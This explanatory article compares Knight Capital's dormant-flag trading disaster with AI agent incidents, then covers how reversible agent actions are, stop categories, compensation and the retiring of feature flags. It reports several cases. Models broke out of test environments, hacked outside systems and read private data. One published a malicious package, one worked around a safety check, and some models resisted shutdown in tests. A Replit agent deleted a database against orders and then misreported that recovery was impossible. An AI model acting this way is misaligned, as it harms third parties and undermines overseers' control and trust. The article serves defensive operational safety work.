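Knight's staff believed that all eight servers had the new code, and Anthropic's believed that the tests were sealed. In both cases a direct check would have shown that they were wrong. The open connection also did no harm as long as the models had no reason to use it. One research model worked on its assigned target until an automatic timer shut the target down after 24 hours. The model then went looking for the target, reached the internet and broke into another organisation's system. The timer worked as intended,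 much as Knight's new flag did, but it turned a hidden fault into an accident. The isolation was a stale control, in that it did not match what everybody believed about it. But Anthropic had never used and then retired the connection, as Knight had with Power Peg, so no old function returned.

In the January incident, a stop control failed. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model then issued a command to abandon the task as impossible, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times but kept working between attempts. It found an outside organisation's machine, got administrator access with a password from a file, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.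 The session ended when the model used up its text allowance.

Anthropic replayed part of the research model's session with a working command for ending an impossible task, to test whether it would have made a difference. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target had gone. This makes it likely that a working command would have prevented the January break-in, but does not prove it, because the January model was a different one.

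The failed command is the closest thing to a broken kill switch in these cases, although the model was trying to stop itself. None of these incidents, nor the four in Gupta's talk, involved a kill switch reused for another purpose, and Knight's flag was not a kill switch. These accidents therefore don't demonstrate that reusing a kill switch would be dangerous, so that argument has to be based on how kill switches work.

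### How fast agents act, and who is watching

SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second. Agents are much slower because the model has to produce text before each action. In the longest account in Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in one session. The sessions lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so it averaged about one to three actions a minute. Nobody was following the session, although a person could have kept up at that rate.

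Gupta gives a similar example in the AI Engineer talk. Two agents in a group of four reportedly kept each other busy for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000, until the bill passed a limit and somebody noticed.

Speed still matters when an agent's action spreads by itself. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it, all apparently run by security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

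The claim that agents act faster than people can intervene should therefore be reworded to say that agents usually act for longer than anyone watches them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes the general point that agents work with less human oversight than chatbots did. Another Anthropic study, as summarised by the software vendor Cosmic, suggests that a person was involved in some way in 73% of agents' tool calls. That leaves about a quarter with nobody involved, and "involved" may mean only that somebody could have stepped in.

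### Harm that cannot be undone

The same study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions, or one in 125, as irreversible. These actions are surely not spread evenly across agents. An agent that edits code in a system that saves every version may go for months without taking one, while an agent that writes to customers sends messages all day that it cannot take back.

In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the e-mail addresses of a real company's users and deleted an account. A backup might restore the account, but it cannot undo the download. The package on PyPI was easy to remove, but its code had already run on other people's machines.

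Some accidents that look permanent can be reversed completely. Gupta describes an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that deleted a live database. According to Replit, the owner recovered all the data with a rollback. Agents can do some harm that cannot be undone, but how much of a given agent's harm is irreversible depends almost entirely on what its tools can do.

### How a model differs from an order router

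In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Most people see the Knight failure in roughly the same way, because the machine did what its code told it to do and people had set it up wrongly. In September, after studying the sessions more closely, Anthropic revised its view, concluding that the open connection was an operational failure but that the models had also ignored evidence and acted recklessly. It would not make sense to criticise Power Peg for ignoring evidence or acting recklessly.

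Power Peg was deterministic, so the same order and code would always produce the same result. A model interprets what it reads, and may act differently each time it reads the same text. This can help. The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, decided that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped, which SMARS could never have done. But when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of the replays. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was a real company, but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise.

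A model that can spot an error may still miss it in the middle of a task. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the session, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as real. Once it had concluded that the internet was a simulation, it explained away almost all evidence to the contrary.

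Text instructions can also lose their effect as an agent works, whereas a feature flag has the same effect however long ago somebody set it. At points just before Mythos 5 did something harmful, Anthropic inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did.

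An order router can fail to stop because its code does not read the switch, but it does not look for ways around a restriction, as a model can. Anthropic calculated that the automatic check on dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked 66% of what Mythos 5 did. In a few replays, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar, although its changes were simple and Anthropic thinks the check would have stopped it eventually. In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

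These tendencies vary between models and may be shrinking. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Most operators use a model on the provider's machines, so they have no servers of their own to miss during an update, as Knight missed one of its eight. But a great deal of text can act as a control on an agent, including instructions, tool descriptions, saved notes and any file the agent reads. This text can be harder to remove than Power Peg, which Knight could have eliminated by deleting it from every server. A deleted sentence may survive in a summary, a stored note or a sub-agent's copy, and the software will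 not report an error if the old sentence contradicts a newer one.

### Is this just ordinary good practice?

A sceptical engineer could reply that nobody needs the Knight case to learn any of this, because software teams already knew in 2012 that they should delete dead code, check every server and test whatever they changed. The SEC order supports this view, since apart from the missing limits on trading, the SEC mostly criticised Knight's lack of routine procedures. Knight did lack one procedure specific to old code, a written rule that staff must retest unused code after working on it, but that rule would only have applied ordinary good practice to code that people tend to forget.

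This objection is largely right about Knight but less convincing about agents, because the usual procedures depend on somebody installing something, which gives the team an obvious moment to review and test it. Google's customers installed nothing on the day the name 03-25 began to refer to a different model. An agent's stored notes may also change after every session without anybody reading them.

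Testing is also harder with AI agents. A single test could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped, but if a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, a team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once. Ordinary good practice still applies, but it has to cover more kinds of change and involve many more trials.

Gupta says that most people who build agents release every change to all their users at once, with no quick way to undo it, as web developers did in 2008. That is one engineer's impression, but if it is right, even the familiar lessons of Knight would be useful to them.

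### What one famous case can tell us about risk

Knight is a single accident, and people remember it because the loss was enormous. For every firm like Knight, thousands may have reused a flag without harm. We therefore cannot estimate from this case how often dormant switches cause harm.

The AI cases do not give a rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs, but the search covered many kinds of work in which a model may have had no open connection to misuse. An earlier search of about 141,000 test runs had missed one of the four. All of this evidence concerns one company and one kind of accident, which had more to do with isolation than with old switches.

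A rough idea of the possible loss is sometimes enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a check for old switches costs $1,000 and would prevent an accident. If the accident would cost about $460 million, as Knight's did, the check is worth buying whenever the chance of the accident is above 1 in 460,000, and few people would want precise statistics before paying for it. If the accident would cost $47,000, as Gupta's runaway agents did, the chance has to be above 1 in 47, so it matters a great deal how often such accidents happen. Most agents are probably closer to the $47,000 case, so Knight's losses justify expensive safeguards only for the few agents that could do very large or permanent damage.

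## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

To work out how much permanent damage an agent could do, an operator has to go through its tools and determine what it would take to put each action right. If an agent rewrites a page in a document that saves every version, the operator can restore the old page exactly, so the action is reversible. If the agent books the wrong hotel room, the operator can cancel the booking but may have to pay a fee. That action is compensable, because the operator can only offset its effects at a cost. If the agent e-mails a customer list to a stranger, the action is irreversible, because nobody can make the stranger forget it.

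An "undo" command is not enough to make an action reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions: there is a complete record of the state before the action, whoever undoes the action already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. The last condition rules out most of what an agent sends or publishes, even if the message is easy to delete.

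Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use and added two extra classes, one for tools that change nothing and one for tools whose changes are hard to reverse because doing so takes outside help or an unpredictable amount of effort. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. Anthropic found that only one agent action in 125 is irreversible, but it counted the actions that agents took, while Waghmare and Sufi counted the available tools and classed each by its broadest effect. Agents presumably read and edit files far more often than they publish things or make payments.

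The labels are also debatable. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and matched the original class for only 75. Nearly all the new ratings that differed were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, so an operator should record those assumptions beside the class.

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

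An exchange can undo a share trade by deleting the record and returning the shares and the money. The New York Stock Exchange did this for a few of Knight's trades. It found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only trades made at prices 30% or more away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose price had quadrupled. The TRADE reported that the cancellations covered trades made between 9:30 and 10:15.

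The exchange's computers could have cancelled the rest just as easily, but its rules did not allow it. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier levels, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2010). That order approved new rules that set the threshold at 30% when an event affected 20 or more stocks. Most of Knight's trades were probably well below that threshold. Even for the 37 stocks that Knight had disrupted most, the SEC reported only that prices moved by more than 10%.

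SEC chair Mary Schapiro defended the decision to keep to the rules. She said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from a firm's own technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. The people who had traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and many had presumably since made other trades that depended on the ones with Knight.

Over the weekend after the failure, Knight asked the SEC to exempt it from some of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused, according to an Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said the trades were plainly an error and "we would have liked to see more flexibility". If the story has the timing right, cancelling the trades would already have been complicated, because Knight had announced on Thursday that it no longer held any of the unwanted shares. Cancelling a purchase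 after reselling the shares would have left Knight owing shares it did not have.

A year after Knight's failure, on 20 August 2013, faulty software at the bank Goldman Sachs flooded the American options market with orders for about 20 minutes. The exchanges cancelled most of the resulting trades, unlike in Knight's case. Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013) pointed out this contrast. Whether a firm could undo a mistaken trade depended on the market and on how far the price had moved, neither of which Knight's engineers could have learned from their own code.

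Knight therefore had to trade its way out of positions totaling about $6.65 billion. Goldman Sachs reportedly took over the position at a discount. INSEAD Knowledge describes the result as a fire sale, in which a firm accepts poor prices to reduce its risk quickly. Knight lost about seven cents for every dollar of the unwanted positions.

Most of Knight's trades were thus compensable, but an action that an operator can compensate for afterwards can still do serious harm. Compensating for the trades nearly destroyed the company and still left some of the harm in place. Wagner reported that Knight also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position.

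### Time, backups and other people's work

An action can move from one class to another as time passes. Some e-mail services hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", and the user can cancel it during that time. A deleted file may sit in a recycling folder for 30 days and then disappear. An operator who classes deletion as reversible should therefore record how long it stays reversible.

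Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work done since. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a file and then had somebody else change it too. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and reversed only the agent's change. This worked when the two had edited separate paragraphs. When they had edited the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

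The same thing happened with a database. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. A check that compared only the database's original and final states would have shown a perfect recovery. These were small tests on invented files, with no two people writing at once, so real systems are likely to be harder.

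Even closing a browser tab can't always be fully undone. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers. An operator who classed "close tab" by its name alone would therefore misclassify some of these cases.

People can also think an action is irreversible when it isn't, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and belonged to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent to make no more changes. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent told him afterwards a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

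Replit kept backups, so the deletion could be undone, contrary to the agent's statement. If Lemkin had believed that statement, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or given it up. Operators should find out before an accident what backups exist, and not rely on the model's description of them.

### Estimating the lasting harm

With the classes settled, an operator can make a rough estimate of what an accident would cost while the agent is being stopped:

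```
lasting harm = actions per minute
             × time to stop, in minutes
             × share of actions that cannot be undone
             × cost of each such action
```

Time to stop is measured from the decision to stop until the last action takes effect, so the estimate leaves out everything the agent did before anyone noticed. An engineer's blog post, *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (tianpan.co), describes a similar figure, damage rate multiplied by stopping time, as the minimum damage from an incident.

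Here are two examples, in which all the numbers are invented:

| | E-mail agent | Coding agent under version control |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 20 | 60 |
| Time to stop | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share that cannot be undone | 100% | 0.1% |
| Cost of each | $5 | $50 |
| **Lasting harm** | **$1,000** | **$30** |

The coding agent acts three times as often as the e-mail agent but does far less lasting harm, because version control keeps a copy of almost everything it changes. Halving the time it takes to stop the agent would save $500 with the e-mail agent but only $15 with the coding agent.

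The $30 figure depends heavily on what the rare irreversible action is. If the action is deleting a live database that has no backup, at a cost of $1 million, the same calculation gives $600,000. A faster stop would help, but removing the agent's permission to delete the database would make more sense. The formula also ignores compensable actions. An operator can estimate those separately, using the cost of correcting each one.

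Popper put Knight's loss at about $10 million a minute, which is $440 million divided by 45 minutes. This well-known average conveys the scale of the accident, but stopping a minute earlier might have saved much more or much less than $10 million.

Much of Knight's loss depended on how it got rid of its positions after the orders stopped. Selling a large holding pushes the price down, so a big position usually costs more per share to unwind than a small one. If we assume, purely for illustration, that Knight's position grew steadily and that the loss rose with the square of the position's size, the first five minutes would account for about $6 million of the final $460 million loss and the last five for about $97 million.

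The real pattern was surely messier, because the failed rollback probably sped up the faulty orders partway through. The loss also depended on how many trades the exchange cancelled and how prices moved while Knight was selling, so nobody could have known its size when the orders stopped.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents new actions but does not undo or finish earlier ones, so the quickest way to stop it can leave the most to clean up. An agent that was moving customer records may have copied 6,000 of 10,000 and deleted only some of the originals. It may have locked part of a database so that nobody else can use it, or rented cloud machines that keep running up charges.

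Designers of factory machines have the same difficulty, and their standards divide stops into three categories. Two equipment makers, Schneider Electric and wenglor in its guide wenglor's *Stop Category*, set out the definitions, which have close equivalents for AI agents:

| Stop on a machine | Equivalent for an agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0, an immediate stop: cut the power at once | End the program and cancel its credentials | Work is left half-finished |
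| Category 1, a controlled stop: bring the machine to a safe state, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current step, then cancel the credentials | A faulty system stays active a little longer |
| Category 2, a hold: stop the machine but leave the power on | Pause before the next tool call and leave the credentials valid | The agent can start again |

Machine operators may use a category 2 stop only to change operating modes, not to shut down in an emergency. Similarly, a hold suits an operator who wants to check something with a colleague, but not one who believes the agent is doing harm.

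The choice between an immediate and a controlled stop depends on whether the agent's next few actions can be undone. If the agent is about to send confidential files to strangers, the operator should cut its access at once, even if that leaves other work half-finished. If it is halfway through a change to a database, and every step is reversible, letting it finish the step may save hours of repairs. A controlled stop still needs a deadline, after which the operator cuts the access anyway. The shutdown steps should be ordinary code written in advance, because a model that has just been behaving badly is a poor choice for deciding how to shut itself down.

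### When the fallback does the harm

A controlled stop can injure people if the system misjudges its situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped completely. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), which suspended Cruise's permit.

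The pull-over was a safety feature. Cruise designed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others. This time the software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, according to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise wrote that the taxi would have stayed still with the corrected version.

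The taxi had stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, according to the timeline that *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) compiled from the investigators' reports. Cruise had staff who could assist its cars remotely, but the taxi was already pulling over by the time they connected. It stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs and the software registered a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least the remote staff's permission before it moved again.

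Staying still can be dangerous, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause another crash. But a fallback that involves new actions relies on the system's understanding of what has just happened, which is especially likely to be wrong after an accident. An agent that responds to a fault by deleting its "temporary" files or sending customers a correction may be acting on the same kind of mistake. When waiting would do little harm, the agent should do nothing until a person has checked what happened.

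### Compensating for steps already taken

Once an agent has stopped, somebody has to deal with the steps it completed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a car. The trip is cancelled, but the customer has already paid for the flight and the hotel.

A database avoids this problem by treating several changes as a single transaction, in which either all of them take effect or none do. That works badly when a job lasts for hours or involves several companies, because the database may have to keep other users waiting until the whole job is finished. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. A saga splits the job into short transactions and pairs each one with another that offsets it. If a step fails, the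 system runs the offsetting transactions for the completed steps in reverse order:

```
book flight     succeeds
book hotel      succeeds
book car        fails
cancel hotel
cancel flight
```

Unlike a database transaction, a saga leaves its unfinished work visible. Other customers may have seen that the hotel was full, and the airline may keep a cancellation fee.

Agents make sagas harder because the model chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer cannot write the whole recovery sequence in advance. In Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025), a model first plans all the actions, with an offsetting step for each, and the system saves the information that the offsetting steps would need. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises another system, STRATUS, which works in small batches. STRATUS records its actions, and an "undo agent" reverses a batch if a measure of severity shows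 that the batch made things worse.

Perera and colleagues relied on the model as little as they could for recovering from failures. Ordinary software records every tool call. When one fails, the software tries it again or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs steps that offset the earlier calls, starting with the most recent. It can find these steps in a list supplied by the developer or the tool's maker, which might pair "book flight" with "cancel flight". Without such a list, it has to use a model to identify them.

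The researchers tested the design on a task in which an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent did this in none of three runs, even when its instructions explained how to recover from failures. A version of SagaLLM did it in one run, and the new design did it in two. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every approach failed in all three runs.

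Three runs are too few to rank the designs, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it. The results still give reason not to assume that a capable model will clean up after itself. On easier airline tasks, where the agent could also succeed by handing the customer to a human, SagaLLM and the new design each succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent.

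If the new design cannot find an offsetting step for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for irreversible actions, which have no offsetting step and may have had the worst effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a safer approach, which sorts actions before they run and requires explicit authorisation for any that nobody could compensate for.

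Sorting actions in advance requires better labels than most tools have. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive but not as compensable, meaning that a later action can offset its effects. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own classes for 481 tools with classes derived from these marks, and the two differed for 118 tools.

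Compensation can also be excessive. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary offsetting steps before it stopped. In a live system, each step could have been a cancelled order or a fee. If several agents work on the same records, undoing one agent's steps may also interfere with another's.

An operator can always restore an agent's conversation to an earlier point but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on other systems, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, lists such duplicated actions among the known failures. Only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back, so operators will have to build much of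 this capability themselves.

### Suitable limits and stops for five deployments

The same agent software needs different safeguards depending on what its tools can reach. The table lists reasonable starting safeguards for five common uses. Limits applied before the agent acts matter most where the recovery step is weakest.

| Deployment | Limit before action | Kind of stop | Recovery step |
|---|---|---|---|
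| **Coding in a sandbox**, an isolated copy of a system | No access to live data, live credentials or the internet | Immediate | Discard the copy or return to the last saved version |
| **E-mail** | A cap on messages per hour, a few minutes' delay before sending, and approval for new recipients | Immediate, including messages still waiting to go out | Delete unsent messages and send corrections for the rest, after a person has checked them |
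| **Payments** | A cap on each payment and on the daily total, and approval for new payees | Controlled, with a short deadline: settle or cancel the payment in progress, then cancel the credentials | Compare the agent's records with the bank's before retrying anything, then request refunds |
| **Cloud infrastructure** | No permission to delete backups, approval for other deletions, and a spending cap | Immediate if the agent is deleting things, otherwise controlled | Release locks, shut down stray machines, and restore data without overwriting later work |
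| **Vehicles** | Limits on speed, area and road conditions | Controlled braking to a standstill, then no movement after a collision until a person has checked the scene | Help anyone injured and move the vehicle only when it is safe; no later step can undo an injury |

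## Retiring a switch, replacing it and rolling back

Operators will eventually have to change or remove every control in that table, and a careless removal can leave a dormant switch behind. In July 2012 Knight tried to delete Power Peg, install its replacement and give the old flag a new meaning, all in one release. It is safer to finish retiring the old switch before starting on its replacement, in this order:

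1. List every switch, with an owner and an expiry date.
2. Find everything that still reads the switch.
3. Turn it off and watch what happens.
4. Delete the code behind it, everywhere.
5. Check that the code has gone.
6. Remove the flag itself, and never use its name again.

### From the list to the last deletion

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, requires at least one owner for every flag on its settings page and notifies the owners when the flag expires. Its developers suggest naming a team's mailing list as well as the one or two engineers who know the flag best, so that the notice still reaches somebody if those engineers leave. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that even when the ride-hailing company Uber could work out who had written an old flag, that person had sometimes changed teams or left. Research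 summarised in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) found that having an owner was important for shortening a flag's life, though teams careful enough to name owners may also be better at removing old flags.

Developers can put a flag's expiry date beside it in the code. Tërnava reproduces an example from Kubernetes, where a comment on one flag says that its feature became final in version 1.33 and that the flag should be removed in version 1.36. A deadline can also help with old flags that nobody has claimed. Chromium's developers announced in *Chrome Flag Ownership* that all existing flags would expire in about six months, and told teams to claim the ones they still used and delete the rest.

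Searching the code for a flag's name will not find everything that depends on it. At the delivery company DoorDash, one file holds the flag's name, a second holds a function that reads it, and a third calls that function to decide what to do. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that removing even a simple on/off flag means changing between 3 and 20 files. Recording which programs read the flag at runtime will reveal more, but a month of records can miss a job that runs once a year. With an agent, the search also has to cover its instructions, tool descriptions, saved notes and any copies held by its sub-agents, some of which may describe the switch without naming it.

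Turning the switch off and watching what happens can reveal users that the search missed. Chromium's flags stop working when they expire, but people can bring them back for the next two versions of the browser. In version 140, for example, people can still restore a flag marked to expire at 138 or 139, but not one marked 137. This gives anyone who depended on a flag without the developers' knowledge time to complain.

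This step needs adapting in two cases. If a release has succeeded, the team wants to keep the new behaviour, so it should lock the flag at "on". If the function is already off, as Power Peg was, the team learns nothing by turning it off again. It can instead replace the function's code with an error that alerts the owner whenever anything calls the function.

Knight turned Power Peg off in 2003 but left its code in place. This is risky even if nobody touches the flag, because a fault in the system that stores the flags can trigger code that everybody thought unreachable, as Barik and colleagues point out. Deleting the code everywhere includes deleting it from backup servers and the saved images from which new machines start. Some copies will survive, because nobody can delete code from a phone whose owner never installs updates.

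The stored flag is deleted last because any code that still looks for it after that will fall back on its default, which may be the wrong behaviour. Keeping the flag for a few more weeks takes almost no effort.

### Why the name should never come back

Suppose Knight had created a new flag for its new function. With invented names, an order reaching the eighth server would have looked like this:

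```
the order carries:       retail_liquidity = yes
the old code checks:     if power_peg = yes, start Power Peg
```

If Knight had used a new flag, the old code would not have found the flag it looked for, so it would not have started Power Peg. The server might have treated the order as an ordinary one or rejected it, and some customers might have missed a slightly better price. Rolling back the other seven servers would also have been much less dangerous, because their old code would not have recognised the new flag.

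If SMARS ignored flags it did not recognise, a new flag name would have protected Knight even though nobody noticed the missed server. A second reviewer or a better alarm would have helped only if it led someone to notice. The SEC did not describe how orders carried the flag. If each flag had a fixed place in the message, adding one might have meant changing several other systems, and reusing an old place would have looked like less work.

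Protocol Buffers, a format that Google developed for passing data between programs, has a rule against this kind of reuse. Each field in a message has a number, and programs use the number, not the name, to identify the field. A number is therefore like Knight's flag, in that its meaning depends on the code that reads it. When developers delete a field, they should reserve its number, and can reserve its name as well:

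```
message Order {
  reserved 4;
  reserved "power_peg";
  int32 quantity = 1;
  bool retail_liquidity = 5;
}
```

Here field 4 once meant "power_peg", and no new field can take that number or name. The Protocol Buffers *Language Guide (proto 3)* tells developers never to take a number off the reserved list. *Proto Best Practices* explains that an old message may survive in a log, or "there could be old code in another server that will break". It also warns that two programs that exchange messages never update at exactly the same moment and that either may later go back to an earlier version, and all of this applied to Knight.

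The operator of an agent could keep a similar list of retired names and have software reject any new name that matches one. If a tool called "archive customer" now deletes records, it needs a new name as well as a new description. Trigger phrases should not be reused either. Suppose an agent sends invoices whenever a manager writes "close the month", and the company later wants the phrase to produce only a report. A session that started before the change may still send the invoices, so the report should have its own phrase. Each new job should also get a new credential, and the operator should cancel the old one. Reviving a deleted account under its old name is risky because some forgotten list may still grant that name access.

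A reserved list works less well for agents than for Protocol Buffers, because a model interprets what it reads instead of comparing numbers exactly, as a program does. A model that finds an old note about archiving customers may pick whichever current tool seems closest. The operator could therefore leave the retired tool in place for a while and have it return only an error that tells the model to ask a person. The model may not obey, so permissions still have to block the harmful action.

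### How fast old flags accumulate

Tërnava counted 603 flags added to Kubernetes and 448 removed, and 3,442 added to GitLab and 3,038 removed. GitLab removed a larger share, 88% compared with 74%, but finished with more flags because it had added so many. Its total grew by an average of 6.5 flags a month, but that average is misleading because GitLab already had 335 flags at the end of 2020, after moving 222 into its main code at once. It had 403 in August 2025, so it gained only a little over one a month after 2020.

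Tërnava found eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab that have lasted longer than any the projects ever removed. One Kubernetes flag had been in its first testing stage for more than six years.

*On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2016 study of Google Chrome by Rahman and colleagues found the same kind of neglect. Half of Chrome's flags survived more than 12 releases, and 53% of the flags meant to be short-lived were still in the code after more than 10. The total number of flags rose steadily over 35 releases, apart from a temporary fall when the developers ran a removal campaign. *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns*, Rahman's later study of Chromium, found that dead flags typically covered only about four lines of code. Remnants that small are easy to overlook, but they can still start a much larger function.

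Hoyos and colleagues found that developers in 12 open-source Python projects removed flags faster, deleting 75% of the flag-related code within 49 weeks. The researchers also surveyed 61 practitioners, about 5% of whom kept kill switches for long periods or did not remove flags at all.

The largest collection is DoorDash's, with over 56,000 flags in May 2026. The company classed 1,659 of them as stale, which mainly means that nobody had changed the flag for 90 days and the code still referred to it. That is only 3%, but DoorDash creates about 2,300 flags a month. It estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove a flag, so clearing the backlog by hand would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours. Some practitioners propose a "one in, one out" rule, under which a developer has to remove an old flag before adding a new one.

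These studies show that developers put off removing old flags even when they know it is their job, but none of them measured how many old flags would do damage if somebody turned them on.

### Leaving the deletion to software

Uber built a tool called Piranha to remove old flags from its code. Piranha takes the name of a flag and the behaviour to keep, and analyses the structure of the code. It replaces each check of the flag with a fixed "on" or "off", then deletes the branch that can no longer run and its tests. Every week Uber's system sent the proposed changes to the flags' authors, who could accept, edit or reject them. By March 2020 the company had used Piranha to remove about 2,000 flags.

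Generating a change took less than three minutes, but getting people to deal with it was harder. InfoQ (2020) reported that engineers processed almost 95% of the changes in the programming language Objective-C, but only about 55% of those in Java. Only 71% of the Java changes passed Uber's automatic tests, compared with 99% of the Objective-C changes, so the Java changes made more work for engineers. Uber added a second program to remind people about unfinished removals.

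Piranha follows fixed rules and could not handle DoorDash's code, where the connection between a flag and its effects runs through several files, so DoorDash uses AI agents. One agent looks up the flag's current value in the live system and lists the files that mention it, and an engineer confirms which behaviour to keep. The agent checks the live value because the default written in the code may differ, and a tool that relied on the default could make the wrong behaviour permanent. A second agent then edits an isolated copy of the code, runs the tests and proposes the change for review.

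Chandratre and Datar examined the 50 most recent removals. Engineers accepted 31 without changes and 14 after minor revisions, and had to make significant corrections to the other five. On average, a removal cost $4.79 in model fees and took 13.8 minutes. At that price, clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for review. The agents ran each removal only once, on Claude models that Anthropic has since surpassed, so another trial could give different figures.

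Chandratre and Datar saw no new bugs in the 50 changes. In all five failures, the agent deleted most of the old code but missed one or two links in a long chain of files. An incomplete deletion rarely breaks anything immediately, so it can pass every test and may still leave part of an old function in place. Checking the deletion therefore has to be a separate step. One engineer also noticed that an agent had kept variable names that no longer described what the variables did.

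Atlassian, which sells the AI coding tool it used, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. With general instructions, the tool missed parts of the code and broke tests, and engineers spent longer repairing its work than they would have spent removing the flags themselves. The team then wrote instructions specific to its code and revised them after each failure. With those instructions, the tool removed 29 of 31 flags without help. The team traced one earlier miss to a gap in its tests.

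These agents' jobs are fairly safe by the previous section's standards. They work on separate copies, version control can restore whatever they delete, and a person approves the result.

### When the clean-up removes the only off switch

Cleaning up old flags can also remove an off switch that operators need. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed* describes an imaginary company that releases an AI summariser behind a flag. The release goes well, a clean-up program proposes deleting the flag, and an engineer agrees. Six weeks later the model's supplier updates it, and at two in the morning the summariser starts inventing clauses in legal documents. Without the flag, the engineer on duty cannot turn the summariser off without installing new code.

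The story is invented, but the rules in real clean-up tools could easily lead to the same result. DoorDash looks for flags that nobody has changed for 90 days, and Uber's system looked for flags unchanged for a period such as eight weeks. A working kill switch may also go unchanged for years. Barik and colleagues acknowledge that Uber keeps some flags for finished features as emergency switches, which makes it hard to detect obsolete flags automatically. Uber lets a flag's author reject its removal, and DoorDash keeps a list of flags to leave alone.

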